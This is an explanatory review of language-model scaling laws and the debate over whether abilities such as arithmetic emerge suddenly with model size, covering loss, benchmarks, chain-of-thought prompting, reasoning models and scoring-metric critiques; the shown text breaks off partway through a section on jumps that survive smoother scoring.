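# Whether abilities appear suddenly as language models scale, and what is still missing for general intelligence

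## How language models are trained, enlarged and tested

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, using patterns learned from a very large amount of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For years developers improved them mainly by enlarging them, which meant putting more adjustable numbers in the model and training it on more text with more computation. Overall, prediction improves smoothly as models are enlarged in this way. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether particular abilities, such as arithmetic, improve just as smoothly or appear suddenly. This disagreement contributes to a larger one about how far present systems are from general intelligence.

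### Tokens, parameters and loss

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. A language model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

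The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers it applies to its input in a long chain of multiplications and additions. These start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and uses general text. Developers don't write in rules of grammar or methods for adding numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed", so what people know about them depends heavily on how they test for them.

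The loss measures how well a model predicts text in pretraining. It is the average penalty per token over a large sample of text, and lower is better. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. For example, if the text reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of −ln(0.5) = 0.69. The penalty would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.01. Guessing evenly among 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

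Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how the parameters should change. Compute is therefore roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

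### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute. The scaling laws for today's type of language model began with Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell along a steady curve as any of the three quantities grew, provided the other two did not limit the improvement. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) then trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which they named GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, they reported that the trend continued over another hundredfold increase in compute with only small deviations.

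The version most often cited now comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can always foresee the next word of a human text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

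With these constants, a tenfold increase in N divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and does not change the other two. In the table, the amount of data is fixed at 300 billion tokens, as used for GPT-3, so the third term is 0.25. The last column shows e^(−loss), which is the geometric mean (a kind of average) of the probabilities given to the right token.

| Parameters | A/N^α | Loss | Equivalent probability |
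|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 2.30 | 10.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 2.10 | 12.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 2.02 | 13.3% |

Each tenfold enlargement buys less than the one before, and the loss can never fall below 1.69 plus whatever the limited data costs.

The constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values made the fit worse. The correction hardly matters for the effect of size. Under the new constants, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers the second term from 0.36 to 0.16. It matters more for deciding how to divide computation between model size and training data, since the old constants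 imply about 70 training tokens per parameter for a large model and the new ones about 20. The formula and the original fitting method are still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

Hoffmann and colleagues also used a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter in practice. Kaplan's team had advised that developers with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better and did better on most tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers now deliberately go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a small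 model with long training is cheap to run. A parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of how much training a model has had, which matters for the dispute about sudden abilities.

### What average loss leaves open

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a small part of it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that a larger model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.01 to 0.9. The model now gets most of these problems right, where the smaller one almost always failed. The penalty on each of those tokens drops by 4.5, but the average loss drops by only 0.00045, which is too small to notice next to the fall of 0.19 between the first two rows of the table. The loss curve would look equally smooth whether the skill had improved suddenly, gradually or not at all.

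In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that a specific task is "a tiny slice" of a model's output distribution, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance improves smoothly. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. The argument shows that sudden gains are compatible with a scaling law, but it gives no reason to expect them.

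Two models can also have the same average loss while assigning different probabilities to individual tokens. On a two-token text, for example, a model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and so does a model that gives 0.9 to one and 0.28 to the other. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks. It made smaller errors when given the probabilities of individual tokens than when given only the average loss.

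Chinchilla predicted every category of text in the Pile, a large text collection, better than Gopher did. Yet on a set of 57 exam subjects, it did better on 51, equally well on two and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores rose and then fell, got worse, jumped late, or followed no clear trend. The 39% is not a fixed figure, because the paper also found that a task could look erratic in one laboratory's set-up and regular in another's. It also cites several studies in which models with equal loss usually scored about the same. Loss is therefore informative about tasks on the whole, but it does not show which tasks a given model can do, and the dispute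 about sudden abilities concerns those individual tasks.

### Prompts, benchmarks and scores

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 by writing each task into the text. In few-shot prompting, the tester places several solved examples before the real problem. A translation prompt, for instance, might give several English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence without one. The most likely continuation is its translation. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. The model's parameters do not change, so it retains nothing from the examples after the test. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, limits the number of examples. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples.

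The prompt can greatly change a model's score. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no examples in the prompt, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the accuracy of Brown and colleagues' smallest model by almost 20% and raised that of their largest by 10%. Changing only the wording of a test can therefore change the shape of a graph of score against model size.

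A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with an agreed way of scoring. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the tester supplies the possible answers. Brown and colleagues computed the probability the model gave each option, usually adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its answer. The score expected from blind guessing, called the chance level, is 25% with four options and 50% for yes-or-no questions. The best-known multiple-choice benchmark is MMLU, the source of the 57 exam subjects above. Its questions have four options, so a score of 27% is barely better than guessing. Average human raters scored 34.5% and experts 89.8%, while GPT-3 reached 43.9%, Gopher 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

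Other benchmarks ask for open-ended answers, and many of these are scored by exact match, which gives credit only when the output is identical to the reference answer. Guessing therefore scores close to zero, and a model that writes 1868 when the answer is 1867 gets the same mark as one that writes nonsense. Researchers later debated how much such all-or-nothing scoring makes abilities seem to appear suddenly.

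### Reasoning models, agents and the harness

Pretraining is now only the first stage. Developers then train the model on selected examples, and after that by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

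A reasoning model is one that developers have trained in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, learned to do this without human examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the developers added thousands of examples in a conversational style and further rounds of training. According to Nature Asia's summary of the work, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark and R1 scored 79.8%, so the model evidently had most of its mathematical skill before the developers added the human examples.

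Reasoning models use more computation when answering, and the formula above accounts for neither this nor reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found that since January 2025 progress had come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation during use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data. A new model's added abilities may therefore no longer come from greater size.

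An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, determines what text the model receives, what information carries over between steps and which tools are available. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. It also warns that results vary between attempts, and that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

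How much the harness matters is still uncertain. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed between harnesses by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Because the study covered so few tasks and only two models, larger effects elsewhere are quite possible.

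Two questions remain. The first is whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers claimed in 2022 that they do, describing "emergent" abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and impossible to predict by extrapolation. The second is what current systems, even with their later training and harnesses, still lack for general intelligence.

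## 2020 to 2022: the claim that abilities appear suddenly

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

Addition is the best-known example of a sudden ability. In 2020 Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions on 2,000 random problems of each type. Each prompt contained 50 solved examples, and only exact answers counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
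|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 |

A 54-fold increase in parameters, from 125 million to 6.7 billion, raised the score for three-digit addition by less than one percentage point. The last two increases in size raised it by almost 80 points. Memorised answers can explain very little of this improvement. The team searched the training text for its three-digit test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

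Other abilities grew steadily. On a task of restoring words with rotated letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), scores rose from 5% to 38% across the same eight models without a jump. Even arithmetic appeared to improve steadily in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which measured the loss on the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. But it also described "phases of learning". When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models gave the correct names almost no probability. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

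Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that developers can forecast a larger model's loss well enough to justify paying for the model, but cannot list the abilities it will have, some of which may be harmful. CSET gave the example of a model suddenly gaining the ability to find and exploit critical software flaws. Defenders would have less time to prepare than if the ability had grown predictably.

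### BIG-bench

A few striking graphs could reflect a selective choice of tasks, so researchers needed a wider set, which BIG-bench provided in June 2022. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by a BIG-bench contributor, describes 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, who aimed to write problems that the models of the time couldn't solve. They tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters and had human experts attempt the tasks for comparison.

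The organisers described each task's curve of score against model size with two measures. "Linearity" is high when the score rises steadily with size. "Breakthroughness" is high when the score stays flat and then leaps once the model is large enough. Tasks that depended mainly on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually. Breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with "brittle" scoring. A score may therefore leap because the task needs several skills at once or because the scoring ignores partial success.

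All the models did poorly compared with people. But by 2025 models had reached the ceiling of BIG-Bench Hard, which consists of 23 of the tasks, and Google DeepMind replaced each task with a harder one in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025).

### The survey that named emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the same month as BIG-bench and made the term popular. The paper calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. The general idea came from *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and a later blog post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Most of the evidence came from published results for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a series of models from Anthropic. Wei and colleagues plotted scores against training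 compute and looked for tasks on which models scored near chance up to some threshold and well above chance beyond it.

Four of their examples follow. The last column compares the compute of the first model above chance with that of the next smaller model in its family.

| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2 |
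| TruthfulQA (questions chosen to mislead GPT-3) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 |

The gaps in the last column weaken the claim of suddenness. No Chinchilla model lies between the two that differ 66-fold in compute, so an ability that grew steadily over that range would produce the same graph as one that appeared all at once. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, made this objection in general terms and expected models of intermediate size to show a smooth transition. They had no such models to test, but the published graphs were consistent with one. A model can also score above chance on a task and still be far from mastering it. Three-digit addition is said to emerge in the 13-billion-parameter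 GPT-3, which got about one sum in twelve right.

The evidence for unpredictability is better, and Word in Context is the clearest case. GPT-3 stayed at chance on this task when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. PaLM then succeeded at its largest size without that change, which showed that experts had drawn the wrong conclusion from the flat curve.

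Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, and two of them agreed on every task labelled emergent. They found 67 emergent tasks, 42 of which only PaLM could do. Another 58 improved smoothly, 45 were beyond every model, and 40 fitted none of these groups. Emergence followed no clear pattern by subject. For example, "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" was emergent and "multistep arithmetic" stayed at chance. The multistep result fits poorly with a simple rule that tasks with several steps produce breakthroughs.

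### Prompting methods that helped only large models

The survey also counted a technique as emergent if it made no difference, or did harm, until the model was large enough. The most influential was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrated it with a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they included the working, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

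Chain-of-thought prompting was tested on five families of models, with eight worked examples for most of the mathematics tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

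In further tests, the score stayed about the same when the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation without any reasoning, or when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. The benefit evidently came from writing the steps first. Reasoning models now write such steps because of their training, without worked examples in the prompt.

Other techniques began to help at very different model sizes. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, could teach a model to follow written instructions. In one early study, this hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at 68 billion, but another team soon got a similar benefit from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Fine-tuning models to write out intermediate results improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters.

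The scale at which models first succeeded at whole tasks also changed. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA had failed, despite having fewer parameters and less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggested better data and differences in design as possible reasons, and said they were not claiming that any ability requires a particular scale. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) later fine-tuned Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model it tested, on 1,000 addition problems. Ada's accuracy rose from 0% to between 0.3% and 99.8%, depending on how the examples set out the sum. The model size at which an ability first appears therefore depends on how the model was trained and prompted, and is a poor guide to the smallest model that could have the ability.

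### What the authors said about scoring

Researchers argued in 2023 that the choice of score creates the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, writing that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", because a long answer gets no credit unless every part of it is right.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) called all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation for the jumps. Multiple-choice tasks also showed jumps, even though their answers can't be partly correct. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained when the scoring gave credit for partly correct text.

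They then measured LaMDA models' loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks. Up to about 27 billion parameters, the models' scores stayed near chance while their loss improved. In the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options at first both rose with model size. A gap in favor of the correct options opened only at about the scale where accuracy rose. Since a multiple-choice score depends on which option the model rates most probable, the earlier improvement could not affect it.

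"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" still classed these tasks as emergent, because the loss didn't explain the jump in scores or make it possible to predict the scale at which it would occur. But the result changes what "not present in smaller models" can mean, since the smaller models were already getting better at the tasks even though the usual scores didn't show it.

### Four meanings of "emergent"

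The survey's one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor prediction, though both were central to the claim. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), by two of the survey's authors, states that performance on many tasks may "unpredictably surge" at a particular scale. An ability can be missing in small models and present in large ones without a surge. CSET compares this to professional basketball players, who lacked their skills at age five and acquired them through many small improvements.

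Other researchers used the word differently. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) applied it to behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Its example was GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, which the developers had not specifically trained for or anticipated. Rogers and Luccioni found that some papers used the word for abilities a model had not been trained for, while others used it for whatever a model learns in pretraining, which is nearly the opposite. The meanings most relevant to the dispute require different kinds of evidence.

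| Meaning | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Sudden | A jump between models of nearly the same size |
| Unpredictable | Failed forecasts based on smaller models |
| Not trained for | Training data that contains nothing similar to the task |
| Emergent in the sense of complexity science | A simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour |

None of these implies the others. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly, but researchers searched its training text only for exact copies of the problems in two formats, which is weak evidence about what it had learned from similar material. Rogers and Luccioni argued that researchers have no good method for comparing test problems with similar training text, and that nobody had shown that any ability arose without relevant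 training data.

### Whether a jump counts as emergence in complexity science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the field has misused "emergence", a term with an established scientific meaning. One of their examples is a fluid. A physicist could in principle track every molecule's position and momentum, but a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, are enough to predict the fluid's behaviour. The three researchers hold that emergence requires a shorter description of this kind, but not an abrupt change.

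To show emergence in a language model, researchers would therefore have to find a small set of internal variables that explains a behaviour without the details of individual parameters. A benchmark score does not identify such variables. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may work only once its last component is in place, so its performance jumps at that point even though nothing has emerged.

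They also reject the comparison with phase transitions such as the freezing of water. Wei and colleagues had made that comparison, and a cross-disciplinary review, *Emergence* (2025), called it "more than just a physics metaphor". Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model stands for a vast number of parameters, each adjusted separately in training, and an enormous body of human writing.

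The critics are right about the evidence. The example of the unfinished program shows that a jump can occur without any new organisation, and Wei and colleagues themselves admitted that they had few compelling explanations for what they saw. But the criticism concerns a different claim from the one made in 2022, when Wei and colleagues explicitly chose a narrow definition about performance and scale. What people call the result does not affect whether scores jump, whether anyone can foresee the jump, or how worrying an unexpected ability to attack computer systems would be for safety.

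The paper also goes too far in claiming that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Taken literally, this would exclude every learned ability, including cases the paper describes as promising. One is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. The paper considers even this evidence incomplete, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics".

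Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses a looser standard and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a network's ability to recognise a cat is emergent because it belongs to the whole network and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of single neurons. Rogers and Luccioni accept that this broad definition fits language models, but note that it fits much simpler neural networks equally well. Because it covers nearly everything a network learns, it can't be used to distinguish abilities that appear suddenly from those that grow gradually. The stricter standard could provide a useful distinction, but applying it requires examining the inside of a model before and after its score rises.

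## 2023 to 2024: whether the jumps come from the way abilities are scored

In April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps can be explained without any sudden change inside the model. They proposed that a model's chance of producing each correct token grows steadily with size, and that the usual scores make this growth look like a leap. Wei and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2022, and the Stanford team expressed it as a formula and tested its predictions. They used "emergent" for changes that are both sharp and unpredictable, so they had to explain both properties.

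### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so larger models have lower loss. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, the same formula determines p:

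p(N) = e^(−loss) = e^(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the tester scores by exact match, so every token has to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is a more lenient way to score the same output. It counts the tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model only ever substitutes wrong tokens for right ones, the average distance is the length of the answer times the chance of an error on each token:

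token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table shows this calculation for a ten-token answer. The second column shows how much larger each model would have to be than the first model if α were −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Probability of each correct token | Relative model size | Exact match | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 11% | 2.0 |
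| 0.90 | 43 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 180 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4,800 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model's errors fall from five to two between the first and second rows, but exact match rises by only 11 points. Between the second and fourth rows, errors fall from two to 0.5, and exact match rises by 49 points. Most of the reduction in errors therefore happens before exact match rises much.

Longer answers delay the rise in accuracy. A ten-token answer has ten times the total loss of a one-token answer, and with α = −0.5 a model needs 100 times as many parameters to make up for that. The same skill can seem to emerge at very different model sizes depending on how many tokens the answer takes. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, and they offer the formula as an approximation.

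Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. The mark changes all at once when the right option becomes the most probable. On a question with two options, if the probability of the right one rises from 0.30 to 0.49 to 0.51, the mark goes from wrong to wrong to right. The Brier score, an error measure from weather forecasting, is here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer. It falls from 0.49 to 0.26 to 0.24, so it changes little when the mark changes.

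This second mechanism explains the jumps less well than the first. A benchmark score is an average over many questions. If models started answering different questions correctly at different sizes, the average would rise smoothly, even though each question is marked all or nothing. The average jumps only if models start answering many questions correctly at about the same size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

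### Success rates too low to register

Small test sets can also make a curve look flat. On a test with 100 problems, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, like the one in the first row of the table, would get all 100 problems wrong about nine times out of ten, and the graph would show it as unable to do the task. With 10,000 problems, it would get about ten right. This problem affects edit distance much less, since even a poor answer usually contains some correct tokens.

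How much the size of the test set matters depends on the benchmark. A small test set cannot explain the original GPT-3 results for addition, because the testers used 2,000 problems of each type, enough to measure even the smallest model's score of 0.15%. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention another cause of apparent jumps, that researchers often test too few large models to see how the curve rises.

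### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models then open to outside researchers, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. By exact match, they showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When the team scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. The team then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

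*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, found this less convincing. Some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and the team that fitted the formula reported no statistical test of the fit. The graphs with extra test problems have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. A model that writes 2,724 when the correct sum is 9,724 is off by 7,000, but only one digit is wrong.

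A more serious limitation is that the two largest models differ 26-fold in size so, as with the 2022 graphs, nobody can tell how performance changes between those sizes.

For the second test, the team surveyed BIG-bench. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. To look for it, they used a formula from the BIG-bench organisers that divides the total change in a model family's score by the typical change from one model to the next. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That share would also be high if most tasks used only those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, so jumps could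 have appeared under other metrics but did not.

Their threshold may have been too strict, however. According to Berti and colleagues, a model family needed an emergence score above 100 to count as emergent. A family of four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. On the other hand, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. With so many combinations, some would appear to show jumps by chance, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that earlier claims had not allowed for this.

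The team could also rescore the outputs of one model family, Google's LaMDA. Its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped on some tasks, but its Brier score showed no jump on them. The team checked only four tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that accuracy had not jumped on one of them.

In a third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create sudden abilities in image models, where no one had reported any, by changing the score. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters, and their accuracy rose steadily, but a jump appeared when the score required several characters in a row to be right. These experiments show that a scoring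 rule can produce a jump from smooth improvement, but they cannot show that this caused the jumps in language models.

The team concluded that some claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, but stated that nothing in the paper ruled out real ones. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a Stanford HAI news article, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". None of the team's three tests involved forecasting a larger model's abilities.

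### Usefulness and hindsight

Wei replied within weeks, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that some jumps do disappear under a softer score but that this does not make them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is any use, and any rule for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary. If the whole answer has to be right, the jump in exact match is a real jump in usefulness.

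Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made a similar point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), using the example of someone training to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height they can jump grows steadily, but their chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period of training. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the rest. In these cases p^L describes the difficulty of the task itself, and a score that hides that difficulty would be misleading.

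For safety, it matters more whether anyone could have predicted the jumps. Wei wrote that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. In 2022 his own team had measured loss on the correct answers and could not predict the jumps from it. He contrasted this with average loss, which OpenAI had predicted for GPT-4 on some tests using models with less than a thousandth of its compute. Other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Barak added that people may not know how to break a complex task into predictable parts until a model has solved it.

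The problem is worse because Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance to explain a jump they already knew about, whereas testers had chosen exact match before anyone knew what the curves would look like. Many teachers would have thought of giving credit for a nearly correct answer without seeing any curves. But there are many ways to give partial credit, and a forecaster has to pick one in advance and then work out what it implies for the score that users care about.

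The GPT-3 addition scores from 2020 show how hard it can be to predict a large model's score from those of smaller ones. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, its exact-match score is p^L. The negative logarithm of that score is the total loss on the answer, which should follow the same power law as the loss per token. For three-digit addition, this loss fell only from 6.5 to 4.7 as the models grew 54-fold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. It then fell from 4.7 to 0.2 over the next 26-fold increase, to 175 billion. A power law fitted to the six smallest models predicts that the largest would get about 3% of the sums right, but it got 80%.

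This is only a rough check, because the six smaller models each got between 3 and 18 of the 2,000 sums right, and a few lucky guesses could hide steady improvement. Still, anyone who had only those scores would have been badly surprised, even with the right formula. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a rival theory in which the power law has a break, so that loss starts to fall faster beyond a certain size. They think each explanation could be true of different abilities.

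Schaeffer's next paper on the subject, written with Schoelkopf and colleagues, gave less reason for optimism about smooth scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) followed each step in the calculation of a score for five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Testers then normally discard everything except the listed options and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. After that step, the correlation was as strong for only about 40% of the questions. Using the Brier score made little further difference, and using accuracy weakened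 the correlation again.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, and wrong if it puts all of it on one other option. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability of each wrong option will change as models grow, and averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. The paper concludes that using continuous metrics such as the Brier score is not enough to make scores predictable again. This significantly qualifies the 2023 paper, which had described changes under such metrics as smooth and predictable.

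### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps don't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Wei pointed to a BIG-bench task that involves transliterating with the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the loss bends sharply. He also cited tasks where scores get worse over several increases in model size and then shoot up, and doubted that any change of metric would make these look smooth.

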